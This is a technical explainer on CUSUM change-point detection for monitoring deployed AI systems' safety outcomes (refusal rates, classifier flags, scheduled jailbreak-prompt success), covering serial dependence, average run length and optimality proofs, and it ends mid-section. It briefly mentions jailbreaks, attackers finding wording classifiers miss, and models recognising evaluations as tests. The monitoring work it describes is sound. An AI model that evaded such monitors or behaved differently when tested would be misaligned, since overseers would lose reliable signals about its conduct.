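# CUSUM alarms for shifts in the safety outcomes of deployed AI systems: serial dependence and false-alarm guarantees

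## What is monitored, and what counts as a false alarm?

Sequential change-point detection is the branch of statistics that deals with detecting a change in a process while its data are still arriving. It began in factory quality control, where an inspector samples items from a production line and wants to learn quickly when the share of defective items has risen, without often stopping the line for a false alarm. The best-known method is CUSUM, which E. S. Page published in 1954 and which keeps a running sum of the evidence for a change. The same problem arises with a deployed AI system whenever someone records a yes-or-no safety outcome for each request, such as whether the system refused it or whether a filter flagged the answer.

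Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* that most pre-release evaluations reveal little about how often bad behaviour will occur in use, because they cover too few situations and models can usually recognise them as tests. They propose simulating deployment to forecast these rates, which developers can then compare with what users encounter. There is no settled practice for making this comparison. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and based on three workshops and 87 papers, lists setting baselines and thresholds as a gap in current monitoring and detecting drift as a barrier. Workshop participants wanted "deviation thresholds" that would trigger a review. Change-point detection provides such thresholds,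 along with a figure for how often the data will cross them when nothing has changed.

### Three streams of zeros and ones

A binary safety outcome is a result recorded as 1 or 0 for one request, conversation or test prompt. Refusals are the easiest to collect. Anthropic screens the traffic of its Claude models with safety classifiers, which are smaller AI systems, and when one stops a response, the API returns a machine-readable stop reason, "refusal". Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* says that this arrives as a successful response, so a customer who watches only error rates will miss it. Refusals that the model writes itself come back as ordinary text, so a stream built from the stop reason omits them. If a new version refused more in its own words and less through the classifier, the recorded refusal rate would fall even though users saw just as many refusals. Anthropic's *Refusals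 and fallback* says that benign cybersecurity or life-science requests can trigger the classifiers, so a rise in refusals may mean that the system is turning away legitimate work, while a fall may mean that a safeguard has stopped working.

A flagged output is not always refused. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a cascade in which a lightweight classifier screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a more accurate classifier. The first stage can flag many exchanges because a flag only triggers further screening. First-stage flags and final refusals are therefore separate streams with different rates. In that work, the refusal rate on production traffic was 0.05%. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it said the safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions on average. Part of the gap between those figures comes from the unit, because a session can contain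 many requests and is counted if the safeguards trigger even once. Anyone setting up a chart therefore has to choose the unit first.

Changes in flags also deserve attention in both directions. More flags can mean more misuse or a more sensitive classifier, while fewer can mean that attackers have found wording the classifier misses, or that engineers changed the classifier on purpose. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that a retrained classifier cut biology-related fallbacks (handovers of a request to a less capable model) by about 85% in testing. A few weeks later, Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that some users could see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. Anyone charting those flags would have seen a sharp drop that was intended.

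A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to give help it should have refused. Successful jailbreaks often go unnoticed in live traffic, so it is more practical to send the system a fixed set of attack prompts on a schedule and record a 1 for each that works. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a set that would suit this purpose. Attacker models wrote prompts on biological, violent and cybersecurity topics, and OpenAI reports the share that the new model refused. OpenAI tested the bare model, without the extra safeguards that real users face, so a monitoring team would have to repeat the test on the whole system. The alarm should signal a rise in successful attacks. A fall is mostly good news, though the model may have learned to resist little beyond those particular prompts. OpenAI took half of its prompts from an attacker model whose output it had kept out of the training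 data, to test whether the resistance generalises.

### The basic terms, on thirty requests

Here are thirty requests to an imaginary deployment, with 1 for a refusal.

Requests 1–10: 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 1 0

Requests 11–20: 0 1 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0

Requests 21–30: 0 1 0 0 1 1 0 1 0 1

Suppose each of the first twenty requests had a 10% chance of refusal, independently of the others, and a faulty update raised the chance to 50% from request 21 onwards. Request 21 is the change-point, where the process generating the outcomes changes, and the person monitoring doesn't know when it occurs. The 10% is the baseline rate, the long-run share of ones before any change. A crude rule is to raise the alarm as soon as three of the latest five outcomes are ones. That first happens at request 26, the alarm time. The detection delay is the number of observations between the change and the alarm, here five. Any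 alarm before request 21 would have been a false alarm.

A looser rule that requires only two ones out of five raises a false alarm at request 12. An operator who ignored that alarm and kept monitoring would have detected the real change at request 25, one request sooner than with the stricter rule. This small gain comes with a much higher chance of a false alarm. At the baseline rate, a given window of five outcomes contains two or more ones about 8% of the time, and three or more less than 1% of the time.

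Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021) illustrate the same trade-off in their survey *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, using a simulated stream of noisy measurements whose average moves from 0 to 0.1 at observation 500. The shift is too small to see by eye. CUSUM detects it after a delay of 60 observations when the alarm threshold is 2, but lowering the threshold to 1 causes a false alarm at observation 112. They add that 60 observations take two months at one per day and one second at sixty per second. For an AI service, the time depends on traffic, and for a nightly set of jailbreak prompts, it depends on how many prompts the team can run.

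An alarm is false if the monitored process had not changed when it was raised. Safety teams also speak of false positives, which Anthropic uses to mean individual harmless requests on which the classifier fired. A stream may contain many false positives, but as long as their rate stays the same, there is no change to detect. An alarm set off by the August retraining of the biology classifier would have been a true alarm because the process did change, even if everyone on the team already knew about it. People have to work out afterwards whether a change was bad.

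### Testing every day

Someone new to the problem would probably reach for an ordinary significance test and run it once a day. Say a service handles 1,000 independent requests a day with a baseline refusal rate of 5%. It will refuse about 50 on a typical day, and 62 or more on roughly one day in twenty, so "alarm at 62" is a test at the 5% level. On any one day that is a respectable test. But over thirty independent days the chance of getting through without a false alarm is 0.95^30, about 21%, and the chance of at least one is

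$$1 - 0.95^{30} \approx 0.79.$$

The 5% false-alarm risk applies to one look at the data, but the operator has looked thirty times. Dividing 5% by thirty to set a stricter daily level brings the thirty-day risk back to about 5%. But monitoring a deployment has no fixed end date, and at any fixed daily level the probability of at least one false alarm approaches 1 over time. The usual solution is to accept that false alarms will happen and limit their frequency using the average run length, which is the expected number of observations until an alarm when nothing has changed.

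Raising the limit also delays detection. With a limit of 71 refusals, false alarms drop to about one in 400 days. But if the refusal rate rises from 5% to 5.5%, the daily count averages 55 and reaches 71 only about one day in fifty, so the operator should expect to wait about fifty days for an alarm. The total count would reveal the shift sooner. After thirty days, five extra refusals a day add up to 150, about four times the standard deviation of a thirty-day total, which is about 38. The daily rule misses this excess because it tests each day's count separately.

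Statisticians call a rule that looks only at the current observation or batch a Shewhart chart. Xie and colleagues write that such a rule loses information, and that Page developed CUSUM to address this. CUSUM's running sum carries earlier evidence forward, which helps most when the change is small. Among rules with the same limit on false alarms, though, the Shewhart chart provably has the best chance of catching a change at the moment it occurs. A daily count is enough to catch a bad update that takes refusals from 5% to 50% overnight, but catching a slow increase requires accumulating evidence over time.

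### Refusals in one long conversation

The calculations so far have assumed that requests are independent, but outcomes within a single conversation are not. Suppose the classifier stops a response during a discussion of laboratory methods because of something in the history, which is still there at the next turn. Anthropic tells developers to remove or rephrase the turn that caused the refusal, or to clear the history, because otherwise more refusals will follow. The record of such a conversation, with 1 marking a refusal, might read 0 0 0 0 1 1 1 1 1 0 0 0. This is called serial dependence, which means that the probability of the next outcome depends on earlier outcomes.

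Suppose the chance of a refusal is 1% after an answered turn and 80% after a refused one. These are conditional rates. A conditional rate is the probability that the next outcome is 1 given everything observed so far, and it generally changes from turn to turn. The long-run rate is constant, and in this example one turn in 21, or about 4.8%, ends in a refusal. An operator who knew only the long-run rate and assumed independence would calculate that three given turns in a row are all refusals with probability (1/21)³, about 1 in 9,300. The true probability is 1/21 × 0.8 × 0.8, about 1 in 33. Some of those triples overlap, since a run of five refusals contains three of them, but even if each run is counted once, runs of three or more are about sixty times as common as the operator would expect. Every alarm these runs set off is false, because the process never changed.

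Engineering choices can distort the record in the opposite direction. Once a conversation has fallen back to another model, Anthropic can route later turns directly to the fallback model for about an hour, to avoid paying for attempts that "would predictably be declined again". A log that counts only refusals then contains a single 1 followed by zeros, which don't indicate what the first model would have done.

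The statistician Yao Xie has made the general case for taking this seriously. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, argues that the natural object of study is the whole history of an interaction, with its prompts, responses and feedback, and that one should treat a deployed language model as a dependent process. Users adapt to earlier answers, tools feed their results back in, and model updates shift the responses. From each completed interaction one computes a score, which could be as simple as refused or not. A detection statistic W summarises the scores up to time t, and the alarm time is

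$$\tau = \text{the first } t \text{ at which } W_t > h,$$

with the threshold h chosen to control false alarms while the system behaves as it did in some reference period. Refusal behaviour is among the things Xie would monitor this way.

Xie also suggests that monitoring of language models may need to look for a change in the conditional distribution of the next score given the past. In the invented conversation, a run of five refusals is normal. An example of a change would be the chance that a refusal follows another refusal rising from 80% to 95%. That alone would raise the long-run refusal rate from 4.8% to about 17%, even though a refusal would be no more likely than before to follow an answered turn.

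Xie's paper, an invited discussion for *The American Statistician*, is a position paper without experiments. It does not establish how strong the dependence is in real traffic or how often this kind of alarm would be false. Anthropic's instructions to developers are decent evidence that the dependence exists for refusals, but they don't quantify it either.

### Whole deployments and single conversations

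Detecting a shift across a deployment, over thousands of conversations with different people, is a different task from detecting that one conversation is going wrong. The two are easy to confuse because they have nearly the same name and a CUSUM can be used for both. *SafeDream* (2026) addresses the second task. Its monitor, which includes a CUSUM, runs alongside a language model, follows a single conversation, and is meant to warn before the model complies with a jailbreak spread over several turns. On three benchmarks, the warning came on average between 1.06 and 1.20 turns before the model complied.

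In that setting, a false alarm interrupts a harmless conversation, delay is counted in turns, and the response to an alarm is to intervene immediately. Across a deployment, the same attack is one outcome among many. If, day after day, one conversation in 10,000 is an attempted jailbreak and the same share of attempts succeeds, then attacks are part of the baseline and a deployment-level chart should not raise an alarm, however bad each success is. It should raise one when that share changes, and the response is then to investigate the model, the classifier or the traffic. This report is about monitoring deployments.

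*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) is a recent example at that level. Its monitor looks for a shift in the text that reaches a safety classifier, so that the deployer knows when it differs from the text the classifier was calibrated on. The parts of the method were evaluated separately and have not run as one deployed pipeline. A chart of safety outcomes instead monitors what the system did with the text.

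A deployment-level chart can also track the warnings from a conversation monitor, because whether the monitor warned in a given conversation is a yes-or-no outcome. If the monitor warned in 2% of conversations for months and then in 4%, the chart is meant to detect that doubling even if every warning was correct.

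## How does CUSUM work on a stream of zeros and ones?

In *Continuous Inspection Schemes* (1954), Page built CUSUM from the sequential probability ratio test, an older method for deciding between two fixed hypotheses, such as a defect rate of 1% and one of 2.5%. In that test, an inspector adds up the evidence item by item and stops when the total reaches an upper or lower limit, choosing the higher rate at the upper limit and the lower rate at the lower limit. Someone monitoring a process has to continue after a decision for the lower rate, because the process may change later. CUSUM therefore sets the lower limit at zero and restarts from zero whenever the total would fall below it. Only the upper limit, the threshold h, triggers an alarm.

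### What each outcome scores

Whoever sets up the chart has to name two rates: the baseline rate p0 and the design rate p1, which is the changed rate that the chart should detect quickly. The evidence in one outcome is its log-likelihood ratio, the logarithm of how much more probable that outcome is at p1 than at p0:

$$L_t = \ln\frac{p_1}{p_0}\ \text{ for a one}, \qquad L_t = \ln\frac{1-p_1}{1-p_0}\ \text{ for a zero.}$$

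The chart starts at $W_0 = 0$, and each new outcome updates it:

$$W_t = \max(0,\; W_{t-1} + L_t).$$

The alarm sounds the first time $W_t$ reaches h. CUSUM adds the scores because the probabilities of independent outcomes multiply, so their logarithms add. The sum since the last restart is then the log-likelihood ratio of all the data since that restart.

In *A CUSUM Chart for Monitoring a Proportion When Inspecting Continuously* (1999), Reynolds and Stoumbos developed a CUSUM chart for items inspected one at a time. It is called the Bernoulli CUSUM because independent yes-or-no trials with a constant probability are known as Bernoulli trials. They found that it detects changes substantially faster than a Shewhart chart of batch counts.

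The example for the rest of this section comes from a 2008 technical report by Mousavi and Reynolds, *Monitoring Markov Dependent Observations with a Log-Likelihood Based CUSUM*. The baseline rate is 1% and the design rate is 2.5%. A one then scores ln 2.5, or 0.9163, and a zero scores ln(0.975/0.99), or −0.01527. A single one offsets about sixty zeros because a one is two and a half times as probable after the change, while a zero is almost as probable at one rate as at the other. Dividing both scores by 0.01527 and rounding gives 60 for a one (the exact ratio is 60.02) and −1 for a zero, so anyone can run the chart by hand. The running total never goes below zero, and an alarm is raised when it reaches 320. On the original scale the threshold is about 4.89, so at an alarm the data since the last restart are at least 130 times as probable at 2.5% as at 1%.

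### Six ones in 46 requests

Suppose the ones are refusals, and the first seven of them arrive at the requests listed here.

| Refusal at request | Zeros just before it | Sum before the refusal | Sum after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 39 | 0 | 60 |
| 111 | 70 | 0 | 60 |
| 121 | 9 | 51 | 111 |
| 126 | 4 | 107 | 167 |
| 138 | 11 | 156 | 216 |
| 141 | 2 | 214 | 274 |
| 149 | 7 | 267 | 327 |

The refusal at request 40 has no lasting effect, because the sixty zeros after it bring the sum back to zero. The next six refusals come close together, and the last one takes the sum past 320.

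When the sum starts at zero, five ones can't raise an alarm because they add up to at most 300. Six ones add up to 360, which leaves room for 40 zeros among them, so the six must fall within 46 consecutive requests. If the last refusal in the table had come at request 157 instead of 149, the sum would have reached only 319, too low for an alarm. A seventh refusal within the next sixty requests would then have raised one.

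In general, the alarm sounds as soon as the latest 61n − 320 requests contain n ones, for any n of six or more. Seven ones in 107 requests would trigger it, for example, as would eight in 168 or twenty in 900. The crude rule of three ones in the latest five used a single window, whereas CUSUM covers windows of every length and requires a higher density of ones in shorter windows. *Sequential Detection of Regime Changes in Neural Data* (2018) expresses this in statistical terms, describing the CUSUM statistic as the largest log-likelihood ratio over all possible change-points, with zero standing for no change so far. CUSUM also gives an estimate of when the change happened. In the table, the sum was last at zero after request 110, so the best estimate of the change-point is request 111.

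An operator who updated the chart only once every hundred requests would have learned of this cluster at request 200. Such batching often delays detection only slightly. In *A general approach to modeling CUSUM charts for a proportion* (2000), Reynolds and Stoumbos found that a CUSUM of batch counts and a CUSUM of single outcomes detected small and moderate shifts at almost the same speed, but the CUSUM of single outcomes detected large shifts faster.

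### Down before the change, up after it

At the baseline rate, a request adds 60 with probability 0.01 and subtracts 1 with probability 0.99, so away from zero the sum moves by 0.6 − 0.99 = −0.39 per request on average. At the design rate, the average is 1.5 − 0.975 = +0.525. Before the change, the sum keeps falling back to zero and spends about 40% of its time there, but after the change it climbs.

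This happens for any pair of different rates, and the reason lies in a quantity called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Take outcomes that really come from one distribution, and ask how much more probable each of them is under that distribution than under a rival. The average of the logarithm of that ratio is the divergence of the first distribution from the second. It is zero if the two are identical and positive otherwise, because data are on average better explained by the distribution that produced them. As Xie and colleagues set out, the expected log-likelihood ratio is minus the divergence of the old distribution from the new one before the change, and plus the divergence of the new from the old after it. For zeros and ones, the upward drift is

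$$D(p_1\|p_0) = p_1\ln\frac{p_1}{p_0} + (1-p_1)\ln\frac{1-p_1}{1-p_0},$$

and the downward drift is the same expression with the two rates exchanged. In the example, the upward drift is 0.0080 per request and the downward drift 0.0060, which are the 0.525 and 0.39 from above on the original scale.

Dividing the threshold by the upward drift gives a rough estimate of the detection delay, 320/0.525 or about 610 requests. The true average is 527 requests when the sum starts at zero. It is shorter mainly because zeros in the stream can't push the sum below zero.

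### Computing the average run length

Because the scores are whole numbers, we can calculate exactly how often this chart will raise an alarm when nothing has changed, rather than estimate it by simulating millions of streams. Brook and Evans published the method in 1972. Before an alarm, the sum can take only the 320 values from 0 to 319. Its next value depends only on its current value and the next outcome, not on how it reached its current value, which makes it a Markov chain.

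Write N(s) for the expected number of further requests until an alarm when the sum stands at s. One request always passes. With probability p it is a one and the sum jumps to s + 60, and otherwise the sum drops by 1, or stays at zero if it is already there. Hence

$$N(s) = 1 + p\,N(s+60) + (1-p)\,N(\max(0,\,s-1)),$$

where N is zero for any value of 320 or more. That is a system of 320 linear equations in 320 unknowns, which a computer solves at once. For p = 0.01 the solution is N(0) = 29,248.6, the average run length. A service with 1,000 independent requests a day would see a false alarm about once a month. The next section takes up what such an average guarantees and in what sense CUSUM is optimal, and autocorrelation, which shortens the average, comes after that.

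Saccucci, Lucas and colleagues, in *A Closer Look at the Equivalence of Bernoulli and Geometric CUSUM*, also give the average wait for an alarm from other starting points. From a sum of 60 the average is 29,148.6 requests, exactly 100 less than from zero, because the equation for s = 0 rearranges to N(0) = N(60) + 1/p, where 1/p = 100 is the average wait for the first refusal. From 319, one point short of the alarm, the average is still 11,864. At the baseline rate, there is about a 45% chance that a refusal arrives within sixty requests and raises the alarm. Otherwise the sum drops below 260, and a single refusal is no longer enough to raise it.

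These starting points matter because an operator may deliberately start the sum above zero, which statisticians call a head start. Saccucci and colleagues recommend half the threshold. If the rate is already 2.5% when monitoring begins, a head start of 160 cuts the average wait from 527 requests to 335, while the average run length falls only from 29,249 to 27,880. The faster detection is worth the shorter run length on the day of a new release, when a fault may be present from the first request. The benefit ends once the sum has fallen back to zero. Saccucci and colleagues report that the chemical company DuPont ran more than 100,000 CUSUMs a day with head starts.

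### Choosing the design rate

Nobody knows in advance how far the refusal rate will move, so the operator chooses the design rate p1 to represent the size of shift they care about most. The chart also responds to other shifts, and the same system of equations gives the speed of its response when p is set to the true rate. Saccucci and colleagues computed the averages below for the +60/−1/320 chart, starting from zero. The drift at a true rate p is 61p − 1.

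| True rate | Drift per request | Average requests until the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (no change) | −0.39 | 29,249 |
| 1.5% | −0.085 | 2,847 |
| 2% | +0.22 | 952 |
| 2.5% (design rate) | +0.525 | 527 |
| 5% | +2.05 | 158 |
| 10% | +5.1 | 66 |
| 50% | +29.5 | 12 |
| 100% | +60 | 6 |

The drift changes sign at a refusal rate of 1/61, about 1.64%. If the rate rises from 1% to 1.5%, the sum still tends downwards, so an alarm requires a chance cluster of ones. Such clusters are ten times as frequent as they were at 1%, but the wait is still long, at 2,847 requests. A smaller p1 would be better suited to detecting a rise of this size.

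A smaller p1 makes detection of large shifts slower. Mousavi and Reynolds compared a design for 2.5% with one for 4% in a stream with slight autocorrelation (0.05), after adjusting both thresholds so that false alarms came about every 17,000 observations. When the rate rose to 1.5%, the 2.5% design needed 2,351 observations on average and the 4% design needed 3,155. At 4%, both needed 195, even though one was designed for that rate. This is possible because the change came after monitoring had begun, and the delay at p1 is guaranteed to be lowest only when the change is there from the start. At 10%, the 2.5% design needed 58 observations and the 4% design needed 51. The larger p1 therefore added about 800 observations to the delay for a small shift, while the smaller one added seven for a large shift. Unless each harmful outcome during the delay does great damage, it is better to set p1 too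 low than too high.

### Falls as well as rises

The chart so far cannot detect a fall. If refusals stopped because a safeguard had failed, the sum would stay at zero. Detecting falls requires a second sum with a design rate below the baseline. The formulas are the same, but a zero now raises the sum and a one lowers it. For a fall from 1% to 0.5%, a one offsets 137.6 zeros.

Bourke (2019), in *Detecting a Downward Shift in a Proportion Using a Geometric CUSUM Chart*, searched numerically for the best charts of this kind. For that halving, with about 30,000 requests between false alarms, the recommended design is equivalent to adding 1 for each zero, subtracting 128 for each one and raising the alarm when the sum reaches 865. The 128 is lower than the formula's 137.6 because Bourke assumed that the change occurs at a random time after long monitoring. The best value was below the formula's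 in all 810 designs, but using it instead of the formula's value typically shortened the delay by only a few per cent.

A halving of a low rate takes longer to detect than a doubling. Bourke's chart detects the halving after about 1,700 requests on average. The +60/−1/320 chart, with a similar false-alarm rate and the same assumption about when the change arrives, detects a doubling to 2% after about 900. The halving takes longer because its divergence is smaller. Each request adds 0.0015 units of evidence on average at half the rate, compared with 0.0039 at double the rate.

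Bourke also tested how ten designs for a 1% baseline, all with the same false-alarm rate, perform when the rate falls by a different amount than the design assumes. The design for a fall to a third of the baseline took at most about 5% longer than the best design to detect every fall by a factor of 1.75 to 10, so designing for a moderate fall seems safe here. The design for a fall by a factor of 1.5 took 31% longer than the best when the rate dropped tenfold.

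To detect shifts in either direction, the operator runs both sums on the same stream and responds to whichever reaches its threshold first. If each sum alone averages about 30,000 requests between false alarms, the two together average roughly 15,000, so the operator has to raise both thresholds to keep the average at 30,000.

### Counting gaps instead of requests

Between two ones nothing happens in the upward chart except a steady countdown, so there is no need to update it at every request. Let Y be the number of requests from just after one refusal up to and including the next. Those requests contain Y − 1 zeros and a single one, for a net change of 61 − Y. Immediately after a refusal the sum is always at least 60, so one can leave out those 60 points and keep the smaller number

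$$G = \max(0,\; G_{\text{previous}} + 61 - Y),$$

with the alarm at 260 instead of 320. In the earlier table, the gaps after the refusal at request 111 are 10, 5, 12, 3 and 8. Starting from G = 0 at that refusal, G runs through 51, 107, 156, 214 and 267, and the alarm sounds at request 149 as before. Since the gaps follow what statisticians call a geometric distribution, this version has the name geometric CUSUM.

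A gap chart suits rare events. If a classifier refuses 0.05% of requests, or one in 2,000, the operator makes about 500 updates per million requests, and a person can check each one. If software does the counting, the request-by-request version is just as easy. Bourke's *Choosing parameter values for a geometric CUSUM chart* (2018) gives ready-made designs for detecting rises from baselines between 0.1% and 4%, and they work for both versions.

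Chang and Gan proved this equivalence in 2001, yet concluded both then and in 2007 that the gap chart was more sensitive. For a rise from 0.03% to 0.18%, they reported an average of 1,018 observations to detection with the gap chart and 1,514 with the request-by-request chart. Saccucci and colleagues traced the difference to the starting points. A gap chart that starts at G = 0 has a hidden head start because it behaves like a request-by-request chart that has already received a one. At a rate of 0.18%, the first one arrives after 556 observations on average. When the starting points match, the two charts raise every alarm at the same observation. Saccucci and colleagues also recomputed the 2007 simulation results by the Markov-chain method and found several of them wrong, which is a good reason to calculate exactly where the scores allow it.

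If the operator updates the gap version only when a one arrives, it can't detect a fall in which the ones stop entirely. Bourke's remedy is to keep counting during the current gap and raise the alarm as soon as the gap is long enough, without waiting for the next refusal. In the design above, starting from a sum of zero, the chart raises the alarm after 865 requests in a row without a refusal.

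## What do the optimality theorems and the average run length guarantee?

Page designed CUSUM to be easy to run and to work well in practice. Statisticians did not prove until 1986 that, in a precise sense, no rule does better. Part of the difficulty was defining "better", because no rule is quickest at every change-point. A rule could concentrate all its permitted false alarms around request 5,000 by using a very low threshold there and a very high one everywhere else. It would detect a change at request 5,000 sooner than CUSUM does, but nearly every other change later. Any definition of optimality must therefore specify how to weigh one change-point against another.

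### The worst change at the worst moment

Gary Lorden, a statistician at Caltech, proposed an answer in 1971. He considered every rule whose average run length is at least some chosen number γ, and judged each by its average delay in the least favourable case. That means the worst possible change-point, preceded by the worst possible history of outcomes. Write T for the request at which the alarm sounds, ν for the change-point and X₁, X₂, … for the outcomes. Lorden's problem is to minimise

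$$\sup_{\nu}\ \operatorname{ess\,sup}\ \mathrm{E}_\nu\big[(T-\nu+1)^+ \mid X_1,\dots,X_{\nu-1}\big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{E}_\infty[T]\ge\gamma.$$

E_ν is the average when the change occurs at ν, and E_∞ is the average when there is no change. The two suprema take the worst case over change-points and histories. The superscript + sets the delay to zero if the alarm comes before the change, and the 1 counts the first changed request as part of the delay.

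The worst history for CUSUM is one that leaves the sum at zero when the change arrives, because the sum can't go any lower and so has the furthest to climb. Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012) point out in *Quickest Change Detection* that the worst-case delay is therefore the delay after a change at the first request. On the +60/−1/320 chart from the last section, that delay is 527 requests. This worst case is common, because the sum is at zero about 40% of the time before a change.

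Lorden proved that as γ grows, the smallest worst-case delay that any rule can achieve behaves like

$$\frac{\ln\gamma}{I},$$

where I is the upward drift after the change, and that CUSUM with threshold ln γ achieves it. Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024), in *Beyond boundaries*, retrace the argument. Take a test that looks for the changed rate from one fixed starting point onwards, and that has at most a probability α of ever stopping if nothing has changed. Start a fresh copy of it at every request, and raise the alarm as soon as any copy stops. Lorden showed that the average run length of this combined rule is at least 1/α. If the change is there from the first request, its average delay is no longer than that of the single test that began there. CUSUM is the combined rule for the simplest such test, which adds up log-likelihood ratios until they reach a limit. The harder half of the proof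 shows that no other rule can do better in the limit. Roughly, a rule that tolerates only one false alarm in γ requests has to wait for evidence of about γ to 1, or ln γ on the log scale, and each changed request supplies I of it on average.

Fifteen years later, George Moustakides proved that the CUSUM whose average run length is exactly γ has the smallest worst-case delay of all rules that meet the constraint, for every γ and not only in the limit. For the example chart, if we ignore the rounding of its scores, this means that no rule with an average run length of 29,249 can have a worst-case average delay below 527 requests. The theorem assumes independent outcomes, a known baseline rate of 1% and a known changed rate of 2.5%. If the rate rises to 4% instead, the theorem no longer applies, although the chart may still do well. Tze Leung Lai later extended Lorden's limiting result to dependent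 data.

With γ = 29,249 and I = 0.0080, Lorden's formula gives a delay of about 1,280 requests for this chart, more than twice the true delay of 527. The ratio of the two approaches 1 only as the average run length goes to infinity, and this chart is far from that limit. To bring them within 10% of each other, the threshold would have to be around 55 instead of 4.89, with more than 10²⁵ requests between false alarms. The formula is more accurate about how the delay grows. Doubling the average run length adds (ln 2)/I, or about 86 requests, to this chart's delay, whether the increase is from 30,000 to 60,000 or from 30 million to 60 million.

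### Pollak's criterion and the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure

Lorden's measure can look too gloomy, since it assumes that the change comes just when the recent outcomes make it hardest to detect. In 1985 Moshe Pollak suggested keeping the worst change-point but averaging over the histories that could have preceded it without an alarm:

$$\sup_{\nu}\ \mathrm{E}_\nu\big[T-\nu \mid T\ge\nu\big].$$

Veeravalli and Banerjee report Moustakides's interpretation of the two measures, in which an adversary chooses when the change happens. Lorden's measure fits an adversary who sees every outcome, and Pollak's fits one who knows how the rule performs but can't see the data. The timing of a faulty update doesn't depend on the chart, and an outside attacker sees the answers to their own prompts but not the outcomes of the whole deployment. Pollak's measure therefore seems the better match for most changes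 a safety team would worry about, while Lorden's covers an insider who can read the chart.

The choice of delay measure hardly matters for CUSUM. Under either measure, the expected delay is longest when the change occurs at the first request, because the sum is then certain to be at zero. The two worst-case delays are therefore equal if both are counted the same way.

The choice does matter when CUSUM is compared with its main rival, which Albert Shiryaev and S. W. Roberts developed in the 1960s. CUSUM looks for the single starting point that makes a change most plausible. The Shiryaev–Roberts procedure adds up the likelihood ratios for all possible starting points, which treats each of them as equally likely in advance. Write Λ for the likelihood ratio of one outcome, so that Λ is 2.5 for a one and 0.985 for a zero in the example. The statistic starts at R₀ = 0 and follows the rule

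$$R_t = (1+R_{t-1})\,\Lambda_t,$$

and the alarm sounds when it reaches a threshold.

Under Pollak's criterion, the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure's detection delay stays within a constant of the best possible as false alarms become rarer. For two variants that start the statistic above zero, this difference shrinks to zero. The original version is also exactly optimal for detecting a change that comes after many false alarms, if the operator restarts the chart after each one. Bartroff and Tartakovsky cite a 2009 comparison in which CUSUM detected early changes faster and Shiryaev–Roberts detected late ones faster. That favours CUSUM in the first days after a release and Shiryaev–Roberts for a system that has run undisturbed for months. CUSUM is also optimal under Pollak's criterion to a first approximation, so it isn't a bad choice for the long run.

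### Why the run length is at least e^h

The Shiryaev–Roberts statistic also provides a short proof of CUSUM's basic guarantee that, when nothing has changed, a threshold of h gives an average run length of at least e^h. Veeravalli and Banerjee use the same idea to set the Shiryaev–Roberts threshold.

1. At the baseline rate, the likelihood ratio of the next outcome averages exactly 1. In the example, 0.01 × 2.5 + 0.99 × (0.975/0.99) = 0.025 + 0.975 = 1.

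2. The expected value of R after the next request is therefore 1 + R, so R grows by one per request on average. Subtracting the number of requests leaves a process, R_t − t, whose expected next value always equals its present value. Mathematicians call such a process a martingale. It models a fair game, and no rule for when to stop playing can make a fair game profitable within a fixed number of rounds.

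3. Stop at the CUSUM alarm T or at request n, whichever comes first. Because the game is fair, the expected value of R at that moment equals the expected number of requests so far, E[min(T, n)].

4. R is the sum of the likelihood ratios over all starting points, and when the CUSUM statistic W is above zero, e^W is the largest of them. A sum of positive numbers is at least as large as its largest member. At the alarm W is at least h, so R is at least e^h.

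Steps 3 and 4 together give

$$e^h\,\mathrm{P}(T\le n)\ \le\ \mathrm{E}[\min(T,n)]\ \le\ \mathrm{E}[T].$$

A false alarm is certain to occur eventually, so the probability on the left approaches 1 as n grows, which gives E[T] ≥ e^h.

Step 4 requires W to be above zero. If the first request is a zero, W stays at 0 and e^W is 1, while R is only 0.985. This doesn't affect the proof, because an alarm never sounds when W is zero. Only step 1 uses the model of the data. If the chance of a refusal, given everything observed so far, sometimes rises above 1%, the likelihood ratio can average more than 1 at that request, so the game is no longer fair.

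### A bound of 133 and a true value of 29,249

On the example chart, h is about 4.89, so the proof guarantees an average run length of at least 133 requests. The exact value, from the system of equations in the last section, is 29,249 requests, 220 times as long.

The loss occurs in step 4, which replaces the sum R with its largest term. When this chart raises a false alarm, R averages 29,249, which equals the average run length because the game is fair. The largest term at that moment is between 133 and about 330. A zero changes the likelihood ratio by only 1.5%, so neighbouring starting points have almost the same ratio and a great many of them contribute to the sum.

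Pollak and Tartakovsky (2007), in *Asymptotic Exponentiality of the Distribution of First Exit Times*, give a formula that explains the size of the gap. For high thresholds, the average run length is about e^h/(Ic²), where c is a number below 1 that corrects for the sum overshooting the threshold. They derive the formula for continuous scores, but it fits this chart well. Dividing by the drift I = 0.0080 multiplies the bound by 125, and the overshoot accounts for the remaining factor of about 1.8. The bound is therefore loosest for small changes in rare outcomes, where each observation carries little evidence. Even in their simulations, where each observation carried 1.6 units of evidence, 200 times as much as here, the average run length was 397 and the bound was 41.

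An operator who relied on the bound alone to guarantee an average of 29,249 requests between false alarms would have to raise the threshold from 320 points to 673. The chart would then take about 1,200 requests to detect the change instead of 527, and would actually average about 6.7 million requests between false alarms. Exact calculation is better when the outcomes are independent and the baseline is known. The bound is more useful when exact calculation is unavailable, because its proof requires few assumptions.

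### From run length to calendar time

An average of 29,249 requests does not mean that the first 29,249 will pass quietly. Pollak and Tartakovsky proved that for high thresholds the time to a false alarm is approximately exponential, like the waiting time for a radioactive decay. Their simulations of CUSUM matched the exponential curve closely with an average run length of only about 120. The reason is that the sum keeps returning to zero and starting afresh, so a chart that has been quiet for a month is no closer to a false alarm than a new one. For a chart with average run length A, the chance of a false alarm within n requests is then

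$$\mathrm{P}(T\le n)\approx 1-e^{-n/A}.$$

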